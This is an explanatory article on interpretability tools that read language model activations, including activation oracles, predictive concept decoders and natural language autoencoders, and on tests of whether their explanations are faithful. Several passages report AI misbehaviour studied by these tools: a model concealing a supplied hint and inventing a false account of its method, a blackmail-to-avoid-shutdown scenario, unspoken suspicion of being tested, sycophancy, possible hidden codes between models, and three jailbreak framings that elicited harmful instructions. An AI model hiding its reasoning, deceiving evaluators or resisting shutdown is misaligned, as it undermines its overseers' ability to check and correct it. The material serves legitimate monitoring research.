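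For describing latents, having activations similar to the target's seems to matter more than being the same model. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model whose activations are very close to the target's, did just as well as the target. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, partly because its activations have a different format. Li and colleagues used a linear map to convert the target's vectors for it. When they first trained the map to match the two models' activations on ordinary text, the 70B model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, its chat version explained the latents better than the base model did (57.1 against 43.5).

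An investigator should start from a copy of the target model or a close relative. This also reduces the amount of training data needed. With 1,024 labelled latents per layer, less than 1 percent of the full set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 percent of its final score on new latents, while Qwen3-8B reached only 35 percent of its own final score.

### Which answers an experiment can check

Answers about patching and hints are the easiest to check. If the explainer predicts that inserting the Rome activation will change "France" to "Italy", the investigator can insert it and see whether the output changes that way. To check an answer about a hint, they can delete the hint and ask the question again. Checking a latent's description takes more judgement, because a person or another model has to decide whether it fits the passages that activate the latent.

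Researchers can check most of the answers that oracles learn to give against text, by comparing a predicted passage with the real one, or a description of a system prompt with the prompt. This tests whether the oracle has recovered something about the text, not whether the target model used it. No single experiment reveals the answer to "What is the secret word?" If the oracle answers "smile", the investigator has to derive a prediction from that answer and test it, for example by ablating the "smile" latent.

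An explainer saves the least work on the questions that are easiest to check. Testing one patch takes about one run of the target model, while an explainer of the same size needs a run for every token of its answer. Anthropic notes the same drawback for oracles, which use more computation to answer a question than the target model used to produce the activation. Describing latents is an exception, because the usual labelling method takes a lot of computation.

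Training on patching results would be more valuable if it also improved answers to questions that patching can't test. We don't yet know whether it does, because Li and colleagues trained and tested a separate explainer for each kind of question.

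## Forcing the explanation through a readable bottleneck

An activation oracle receives the whole activation together with the question. If it answers "smile", nobody can see which part of the activation led to that answer, and the wording of the question may have helped it guess. Some researchers therefore put a bottleneck between the activation and the answer, something short and readable that must contain everything the explainer learns about the activation. The bottleneck is a list of concepts in a predictive concept decoder (PCD) and a few short paragraphs of text in a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

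If an answer is wrong, the investigator can check whether the mistake was already in the bottleneck. But any information that doesn't fit through the bottleneck is lost.

### How a predictive concept decoder works

Huang and colleagues built their PCD for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the activation $a$ at each token, the encoder computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\big) .$$

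Each of the 32,768 rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction of one concept. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns them back into a vector $a'$ of the original size. A TopK SAE does almost the same calculation, but here training never compares $a'$ with $a$. Instead, $a'$ enters the decoder at its first layer, as if it were a word. The decoder is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter.

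The encoder never receives the question, so it can't work out the answer itself and switch on an arbitrary concept as a code for "yes". The decoder never receives the original activation, so it can't bypass the concepts by reading the activation directly.

The bottleneck is wider than "16 concepts" suggests, because the limit applies to each token. For a 16-token passage, the decoder receives up to 256 active concepts. It also receives the strength of each one, which a person who reads only the labels doesn't see.

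To train the pair, the team cuts web text into passages of 48 tokens and divides each into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of equal length. The target model reads the prefix and the middle. The encoder processes the activations from the middle only, and the decoder has to predict the suffix, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p\big(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1},\ \text{concepts}\big)$$

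Suppose the first two parts come from an angry restaurant review and the suffix begins "The food was". The decoder has not seen the review, so it can predict "cold" over "delicious" only if the concepts include some information about the reviewer's mood. The prefix matters too, because attention can move information from it into the activations of the middle.

As in an SAE, many concepts stop being active. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of them died. Adapting the remedy that Gao and colleagues used for SAEs would have doubled the number of passes through the decoder, so Huang and colleagues chose a cheaper one. For each activation, they take the 500 inactive concepts whose directions $w_i$ fit it best and push them slightly towards it:

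$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{\varepsilon}{500} \sum_{i} w_i \cdot a$$

This kept over 90 percent of the concepts active and made them easier to interpret in longer runs. Interpretability plateaued after 72 million tokens, so the team used that version for all its other tests.

### Learning to answer questions

After this first stage, the PCD can continue web text but has not been trained to answer questions. In the second stage, the encoder stays frozen and the decoder learns to answer multiple-choice questions about what the target model assumes about a user. In one example, the system message states that the user is a woman, and the user asks about brain fog and poor concentration. The decoder receives only concepts from the user's message and has to pick the gender the target model assumes.

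These labels are somewhat better than LatentQA's, which describe the instruction whether or not the target model follows it. To build the dataset, researchers asked the target model several questions after each dialogue and kept only the dialogues where its answers fitted the attribute, so the correct answer reflects something about the target model's behaviour. The decoder was trained on 78 attributes, such as employment and marital status, and tested on gender and age.

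To measure how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy, Huang and colleagues trained a LatentQA decoder on the same data. This decoder has the same design as the PCD's but receives the full activations. With little first-stage training, the PCD did much worse than LatentQA. From 36 million tokens onwards, the two were about equally accurate.

A second comparison replaced the PCD's encoder with the team's best SAE and kept it frozen through both training stages. This version did poorly, which suggests that a decoder can't necessarily use a dictionary just because it reconstructs activations well. Apparently the concepts have to be learned together with the decoder.

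Concepts that help the decoder are not always easy for a person to interpret. In one example, the target model assumed the user was male, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reader can guess the connection, but only after seeing the decoder's answer.

### Where the bottleneck helps and where it hurts

Huang and colleagues also tried the PCD on three kinds of unusual behaviour. They compared it with LatentQA, with asking the target model directly, and with the same PCD after removing the bottleneck, so that the decoder received the original activations.

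In the first test, three jailbreaks got the target model to give instructions for 50 harmful actions, such as building a bomb. One jailbreak hid the request in a dream, another put it among harmless requests, and the third split it into three words in a storytelling game. The team gave the decoders activations from the prompt but not from the reply, and asked them what the assistant was thinking about. An answer counted as a success only if it named the whole harmful action. On the dream prompts, the PCD succeeded 50 percent of the time, and every other method stayed below 30 percent. On the three-word game, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the PCD's success rate. Letting 32 concepts through also helped, even though training had used 16, but 64 sometimes made results worse.

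These scores make the methods look better than they are, for two reasons. The team reported the best of three phrasings of the question for each method and jailbreak. More importantly, the dream prompt and the one with harmless requests both contain the harmful action in plain words, so a decoder could count as aware just by recovering those words from the activations, however the target model interpreted them.

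In the second test, the target model had to give a very large prime number and was shown the answer as a "top-secret shortcut" that it must not mention. When asked afterwards, it usually claimed to have used a clever trick, which it had made up. The PCD without its bottleneck revealed the hint most often, closely followed by LatentQA. With a bottleneck of 16 concepts, the PCD began to reveal the hint only after 72 million tokens of training. Text inversion may again explain these results, since some of the decoder's answers repeated the phrase "top-secret shortcut".

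Text inversion can't explain the decoder's success on the third test, because the user's message was just "Hi." The researchers added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as trumpets or denim, to the target model's activations, then asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about anything specific. The PCD named the right concept much more often than LatentQA or the target model itself, although it had never been trained on altered activations. With enough training, it did as well with the bottleneck as without it.

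Surprisingly, the PCD with its bottleneck removed after training did substantially better than LatentQA on jailbreaks, although the two then had the same architecture and had trained on the same data. Huang and colleagues suggest that training through the bottleneck makes the decoder pay attention to finer details. If so, one could train with the bottleneck and remove it whenever accuracy matters more than traceability. But the bottleneck was there so that answers could be traced to concepts, and without it they can't be.

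The PCD's encoder still did worse than an SAE as a plain dictionary. When the team looked up the 16 directions closest to each injected vector, the SAE's labels were relevant more often.

### Tracing an answer to its concepts

Huang and colleagues looked up the concepts behind two kinds of surprising answer from the decoder. The first kind came up with 50 harmful requests that the target model had refused, usually citing the user's safety. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half of the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts and responsibility.

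This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though the team treats it as independent because the labels came from a separate procedure. The label starts with "tokens like '.'", so the concept may respond partly to full stops, which appear in nearly any prompt. Without knowing how often the concept is active on harmless requests, we can't tell whether 48 out of 50 is remarkable. The question also offers only two choices, one of which invites an answer about self-protection. A better test would be to delete the concept from the list, ask again, and see whether the decoder still mentions liability.

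The second case is more convincing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what the model was considering besides numbers, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 percent of its answers, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 percent of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error. Unlike the decoder's answers and the concept labels, that experiment tested the target model itself.

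### Using text as the bottleneck

A list of concepts can't easily express how they relate to one another. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could mean that the dog bit the man or that the man bit the dog. A sentence can express the difference, so several groups use text as the bottleneck instead. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), one model reconstructs the original text from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction alone.

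The NLA has no question at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make its verbalizer and its reconstructor from copies of the target model:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The researchers replace the embedding of one special token in this prompt with the activation, scaled by a constant.
2. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it.
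3. The reconstructor reads these passages inside another fixed prompt. It has only the layers up to the one that produced the original activation. A learned linear map with an offset converts its activation at the last token into the rebuilt vector.

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression. The reconstructor predicts an activation from a text, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error between that prediction and the activation the text should produce.

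The verbalizer is harder to train. It samples one word at a time, and because each word is a discrete choice, the error's gradient can't pass back through the text. Reinforcement learning avoids this by treating the error as a score for the finished description. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions. Suppose it writes four for an activation of the "smile" model, and the reconstructor's errors are 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.4, so training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the other two roughly as they were.

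### The warm start

The researchers first fine-tune both halves on activations paired with summaries of the text that led up to them. Without this step, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because both halves start as copies of the target model, which has never received an activation as input in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, with instructions to name the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about".

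Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt suggests the kind of answer it is supposed to elicit. The style of the summaries persists through the rest of training, and a KL penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting far from it. So an NLA explanation reads like a report of a model's thoughts partly because Claude was asked to imagine what such thoughts might be.

The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* bases its criticism on this point, arguing that readability comes from the warm start and the penalty and is therefore not evidence that a description is correct.

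### What the reconstruction score means

Researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Take two activations of length one, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a squared error of 0.5 for each. If the NLA rebuilds them as (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), its squared error for each is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

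The score depends on how varied the activations are. If they all pointed in similar directions, so that guessing the average had an error of only 0.1, the same error of 0.08 would give an FVE of 0.2. Scores from different models or layers are therefore hard to compare.

After the warm start, the FVE is usually between 0.3 and 0.4, so an ordinary summary of the preceding text recovers about a third of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by roughly the same amount.

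### Identifying an activation without describing it

Chalnev independently developed almost the same method at about the same time and described it in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. His version uses the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The warm-up uses about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and token prediction instead of summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

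The rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals. In a test with 1,000 activations, the vector rebuilt from a description was closest to the right activation 95.7 percent of the time. That sounds like proof of good descriptions, but Chalnev warns that it mostly confirms that the training worked. He also gave the descriptions to GPT-5 and asked simple questions about the original text, then compared the answers with those of linear probes on the same activations:

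| Question about the text | Linear probe (% correct) | GPT-5 with the description (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about sports? | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0 | 61.3 |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The descriptions could be used to pick one activation out of a thousand, but they identified the language of the text no better than chance. Adding other languages to the training data raised the language score to 78.5 percent. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's result as the earliest evidence that this kind of training can produce text that identifies an activation without describing it.

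The descriptions were often right about the situation but wrong about the details. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev attributes this to the second model being a fine-tuned copy of the first, which makes guessing the text that caused an activation the easiest way to reproduce it. Training rewards only words that put the second model into a similar state, whether or not they describe what the activation means.

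He found the same problem with arithmetic. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe could read the first digit of the answer from the activation every time, but the description contained that digit only 52 percent of the time.

These results show that a high reconstruction score is not enough. They come from an interim report that used a small model and a modest amount of training, so we can't judge from them how good the larger NLAs are.

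### Checking for hidden codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code, which researchers call steganography. The order of the paragraphs or an odd choice of synonym might carry information that no human reader would notice. A person could then read the explanation and still miss the information the reconstructor was using.

To test whether the explanations contained a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled their paragraphs, paraphrased them or translated them into French, and measured how much worse the reconstructions got. These changes keep the meaning, but a code that depends on exact wording should not survive translation. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Removing contradictory statements or shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but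 both changes also remove ordinary information.

This is good evidence against a code based on wording or order. But a phrase could still carry different information for the reconstructor than for a person, provided it has the same effect after translation. The team also expects that a code would appear if training continued long enough.

The verbalizer could also cheat by copying the input. Its explanations are shorter than the passages used in training, so it can't copy everything, but it sometimes quotes whole sentences. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports more copying when the verbalizer receives activations from more tokens. The standard NLA for Qwen3-8B repeated 2.8 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 11.2 when it was given activations from 12 neighbouring tokens.

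### Whether more training gives better explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring traits of a user from the text. Scores generally rose with the FVE, although some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent on classification questions. The tasks are useful for comparing stages of training, but they don't show that anyone needs an NLA to do them, because a language model given the full text would do well on all five.

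Bazzani and Mossing found that more training can also make explanations less useful. They followed 12 training runs for 500 steps, and all scores rose sharply in the first 100. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing the secret word of Taboo models and at naming injected concepts. But they got worse at revealing in which period a book was written and at naming a plausible technique for a maths problem, even though the reconstructions continued to improve. This is probably because the text has limited room, so training replaces the period of a book with some detail of the last sentence if that detail helps the reconstructor more.

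The test of book periods measured something that the target model could not report. Under nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B guessed the period, or the author's age or native language, better from NLA explanations of its activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. An auditor with a stronger model may therefore do better by having it read the text.

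A standard NLA also reads only one layer, and the information may be in another. For six Taboo words, including "smile", the standard NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, where it had been trained. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that receives activations from 28 layers at once. It did better on these six words and about as well or better on the other tests.

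### Steering by editing an explanation

The reconstructor can turn any text into a vector, so researchers can test an explanation by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Without intervention, the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model was planning its rhyme.

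The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference as a steering vector:

$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

They added this only at the line break. When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and about half of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", though some were barely coherent. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, where earlier research had located the layer that handles the planning.

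A vector for "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned to. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 then almost always gives an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. This produced odd answers more often than a random vector did, although the edit had not mentioned odd numbers. However, the model's behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

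Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and works much like an extra line in the prompt. On this reading, the activation clearly affects the choice, but it could represent the instructions rather than a belief.

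Another limit of both experiments is that they depend more on the reconstructor than on the verbalizer. A reconstructor that has learned which directions go with "reward" and "penalty" could produce a working vector from almost any text. Repeating the edit on an invented explanation would be a useful control. If that edit steered the model just as well, the original result would be little evidence that the verbalizer's explanation was correct.

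### Detecting whether a model thinks it is being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, but they could also suspect it without saying so. In a scenario where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", while the model's own text contained nothing similar.

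No one can directly observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make it more or less suspicious of being tested, and checked whether the NLA's output changed accordingly. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each reply and counted the reply as aware if a grading model found a clear reference to being tested in at least one explanation. The grading model agreed with the human grades on 97 percent of the 186 explanations that two of the researchers graded by hand.

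Measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never expressed suspicion in its text. Anthropic reports rates of 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified (a well-known set of coding problems), 16 percent for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1 percent for real conversations on claude.ai. Among 50 internal coding transcripts, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

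The second manipulation was steering. The researchers computed a vector from prompts that tell the model it is being tested and matched prompts that don't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting the vector lowered it.

Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a lab. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

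The three results are consistent and make it very likely that the NLA picks up some real difference between tests and ordinary use, but it is less clear what that difference is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the results would be the same if the activations encoded that a prompt was artificial or had the format of a benchmark. This seems most plausible for SWE-bench, where some explanations contained the benchmark's name. A model can recognise a familiar kind of problem without suspecting that someone is watching. The steering vector is closer to the idea of being tested, but an explainer that can name injected concepts should detect it whether or not the unaltered model believes it is being tested.

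The percentages are also hard to interpret because they depend on how many tokens are sampled. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, sampling 50 per reply would make about 5 percent of replies look aware. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it detected awareness less often than the model openly stated its suspicion, probably because it sampled only 50 tokens from a reply that runs to thousands. The team recommends using the measure only to compare conditions.

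Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two drawbacks to simply asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. The model might connect clues that it had not connected while writing the reply, and it might not answer honestly. They acknowledge that a linear probe may also avoid both problems, and a probe would need far less compute.

### Suggesting explanations nobody asked about

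NLAs are probably most useful when an investigator doesn't yet know what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations referred to that language long before the first foreign word appeared, and often before anything in the prompt pointed to it. The team suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies, and a search turned up such data. An oracle could have confirmed the idea only if someone had thought to ask about the user's native language.

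In another case, the model ignored the output of a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492, and reported the correct answer, 491. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this by showing that "ends with 91" latents were already active on the original problem. In both cases, the NLA supplied the hypothesis and another method confirmed it. This check is sensible because individual statements in NLA explanations are often false.

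### What it costs

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or nearly 600 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Neuronpedia lets anyone query ready-made NLAs for this model and for Llama 3.3 70B without training their own.

One NLA may also work on several related models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that NLAs lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of their target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers, without retraining them, to Taboo models. With the same prompt, the verbalizer gave different answers for three models with different secret words, so it can't have been working from the prompt alone.

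Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this about the practical limit for a single transcript, and monitoring a whole training run is not feasible. An SAE or a probe needs only a few simple operations per token.

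Bazzani and Mossing tried to save effort by averaging the activations over several tokens and explaining the average. As with turn-averaged SAEs, this works for information that is spread over many tokens. Explanations of averaged activations were better at revealing that the model had made up a result, as long as the averaging window didn't extend beyond the made-up passage. The secret word of a Taboo model got harder to find as the window grew, because explanations mention it mostly at the start of the assistant's turn. Training on averaged activations reduced this effect.

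### NLAs as a starting point for oracles

An NLA can't answer questions, but its verbalizer has already learned to read activations and can be fine-tuned into an activation oracle, which can answer them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the LatentQA data, starting from verbalizers for Opus 4.6 taken from four points in training. All four of the resulting oracles did better than one trained on the same questions starting from plain Opus 4.6.

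The reinforcement learning contributed less to this than one might expect. The verbalizer given only the warm start sometimes produced a better oracle than ones trained for longer. Predicting the tokens before an activation, the simple extra task that Karvonen and colleagues use, was often about as good a preparation and took less compute. One side effect was that, after two or three million examples, the oracle sometimes tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

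Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 percent in either direction. For now, someone who wants an oracle has little reason to train an NLA first.

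## Checking that a verbal explanation comes from the activation

If an activation oracle reads an activation from the "smile" model and correctly answers that the secret word is "smile", it may still not have found the word in the activation. An oracle is a complete language model that is given a question, so it can reach the right answer in ways that have little to do with what the target model was computing.

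### Four ways for a fluent answer to go wrong

Text inversion is the problem researchers discuss most. An activation carries a lot of information about the words around it, and more than half of an oracle's training examples ask it to recover those words. If the target model has just written that the secret thing "spreads across your face", an oracle can recover the phrase and infer the answer, "smile", from it. The oracle would give the same answer even if the target model did not represent that word at all.

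An oracle starts as a copy of the target model, so its weights encode the same facts, and it can answer from those instead of from the activation. It can also pick up cues from the question, since "Is the model hiding something?" suggests that it is. And it can confabulate specific details that are false.

| Problem | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Text inversion | Use activations from identical text in different contexts, or from differently fine-tuned models. Also ask a model that has the text but no activations |
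| The explainer's own knowledge | Ask the same question without any activations |
| Cues in the question | Rephrase or reverse the question, and ask it about activations for which the answer should differ |
| Confabulated detail | Check the detail against the transcript, and see whether it survives new samples and swapped activations |

The cleanest of these tests runs the same text through different fine-tunes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* ran this test on 12 Taboo models, made by fine-tuning four base models to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The prompts asked for the secret word but contained none of the three. The explanations named the model's own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and another model's word at 2.8 percent at most.

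The ratio between these rates matters more than the rates themselves. If a word turns up at least four times as often when it is the true secret, that is evidence that the explanations draw on the activation, even though most of them don't mention the word. Text inversion can't produce this difference, because the text was the same, and neither can the verbalizer's own knowledge. But Taboo models are an easy case, because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces.

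### Oracles on safety tasks

The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released had done well on Taboo models. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen3 oracles on tasks further from the oracles' training data. They designed three of these tasks so that recovering nearby text would not help, and on all three the oracles did about as well as guessing.

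In the first test, Qwen3-32B had to solve arithmetic problems without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict each answer before the model wrote it. The oracle kept giving "10" and "12", whether the right answer was 138 or −8369. The team did not check whether the right number was also high on the oracle's list of candidates. A linear probe would have helped show whether the answer was in the activation at all.

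The second task tested whether the oracle could recognize sycophancy. The researchers found questions that the model reliably answered with A, but with B when the user hinted at preferring B. In those cases, the model argued for B without mentioning the user. The oracle received activations from 10 replies with a hint and 10 without, and had to detect whether the user had influenced the answer. Given activations from the whole reply, it reached an AUC of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. With only 20 replies, that could easily be luck. A linear probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on the data they had trained it on, which inflates the score.

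The third task used pairs of problems, one complete and one missing information such as the length and width of a swimming pool. It tested the oracle on 54 neutral phrases that could appear in the reasoning about either version, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59 percent of the time when nothing was missing.

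The oracle did a little better at explaining why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. About 10 percent of its answers were both correct and specific. After the team removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, half of these answers remained, or about 100 out of 2,300.

To find out what the remaining successes depended on, the researchers inserted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning and kept the tokens at the reading point the same. In one case, the original reasoning checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the point where it read the activations. Across the 15 edited cases, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before that point. The oracle was using the activations, since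 the tokens it read were unchanged, but apparently only to recover words from slightly earlier in the text.

A separate experiment showed that an explainer can answer from facts stored in its own weights rather than from the activations. Qwen3 models have learned facts about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they refuse to discuss them or give false answers. The oracle revealed some of these facts, but it sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. Its training had evidently weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen3, so it was repeating facts it had already learned. Without the no-activation run, the oracle would have appeared to extract these facts from the activations.

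Many answers were also too vague to be wrong. Claude Opus judged 49 percent of the answers to 77 questions about reasoning in mathematics, physics and logic to be vague or generic. Other answers got the details badly wrong. For one problem about arranging objects in a circle, the oracle correctly mentioned arrangements but then discussed the letters of "BANANA", which were unrelated to the problem.

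The oracles did show some signal on narrower tasks:

| Task | Oracle | Language model with only the text at the reading point |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the type of change in reasoning from four options (15 questions) | 66% correct | 47% correct |
| Predicting the next tokens | F1 of 0.38 | F1 of 0.30 |
| Recovering the previous tokens | F1 of 0.45 | F1 of 0.20 |

In the clearest success, the researchers steered the model with a weak "pirate" vector. A language model that read the output detected no change, but the oracle did. Text inversion can't explain this result, because the text barely changed. As with the Taboo models, though, the researchers had added the signal themselves.

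### A better recipe and a benchmark

Vague and invented answers may come partly from the training data. The LatentQA questions are about details of a complicated prompt, and the activations may not contain those details. The oracle must still answer when it can't recover them, and a typical or noncommittal answer minimises its loss, so training on these questions teaches it to guess.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replaced these questions with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet split a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. The team also made three smaller changes. They used the target model's own reasoning instead of web text for token prediction, supplied activations from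 five neighbouring layers, and doubled the injection strength of the activations.

They measured the effect with AObench, a new set of 11 evaluations that includes several of the tasks from Jakkli and colleagues. One of its evaluations uses identical tokens from different contexts to check whether the oracle's answer changes. Scores are adjusted so that guessing gives zero:

| Training recipe for Qwen3-8B | AObench score |
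|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original with the model's own reasoning instead of web text | 0.274 |
| Original with the new questions | 0.310 |
| All four changes | 0.435 |

The vagueness score, where higher means more specific, rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative improvement from a very low start. Hallucination is harder to judge, because an oracle that makes more specific claims has more chances to be wrong. Bauer and colleagues adjust for this and report that their score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent, though they still describe hallucination as frequent. They made both the recipe and the benchmark, and they warn that the language models they used as judges are noisy.

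The oracle's performance also depends on how many tokens it receives activations from. On a task about changes in reasoning, the original oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with the activation of the last token alone and 2.10 with those of the last 50. It matched Qwen3-8B answering from the full text at about 20 tokens and did better at 50. Jakkli and colleagues may therefore have underestimated the oracle in the experiment where they gave it activations from only a few tokens. But supplying more activations also makes text inversion easier.

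The most informative comparison would be with a model trained on the same questions but given the preceding text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in the project and got similar performance, though they don't consider the result reliable enough to be strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle would be no better for monitoring a model than one trained to answer from the text, but it could still show which information is present at a particular layer and token.

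### Thresholds, confidence and agreement

An oracle can contain the right information and still give useless answers because its confidence is miscalibrated, meaning it doesn't match how often the oracle is right. Suppose an oracle is asked whether each of four replies is sycophantic. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" is −1 and −1.5 for the two sycophantic replies, and −2.5 and −3 for the two honest ones. All four differences are negative, so the oracle always answers "no" and is right half of the time. But both sycophantic replies have a higher difference than either honest one, so ranking the replies by this difference gives a perfect AUC of 1.

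Bauer and colleagues found a milder version of this in the original oracle. On their sycophancy task, its accuracy was 0.50 but its AUC was 0.83, and the AUC depended less on how they phrased the question. They conclude that the poor results Jakkli and colleagues reported on such tasks were largely due to poor calibration. This may be too generous to the oracle, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC of only 0.60, although on a different set of replies from a larger model. If they calculated that AUC from yes-or-no answers instead of logits, however, poor calibration would affect it too.

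For open questions, an investigator can sample several answers and see how often they agree. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, 94.3 percent of the answers were right, but only a fifth of the cases were left.

This is an easy way to find the answers worth following up. However, the 94 percent figure applies only to Taboo words, and agreement between samples can't reveal an error the oracle makes every time. For example, an oracle that answers "12" to every arithmetic problem would give the same answer in every sample. Swapping in activations from another problem would expose this error, because the answer would still be "12", so it makes sense to use both checks.

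### Blind spots after fine-tuning

All the errors so far lead an explainer to report something it did not read from the activation, but an explainer can also fail to report something the activation contains. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training can cause this failure for a particular concept.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". For each of these models, they trained an oracle on its activations, using the usual questions. One would expect the oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf". It was much worse than the others. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the exact word for models that had trained only on Taboo conversations and gave helpful hints:

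| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word recovered | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
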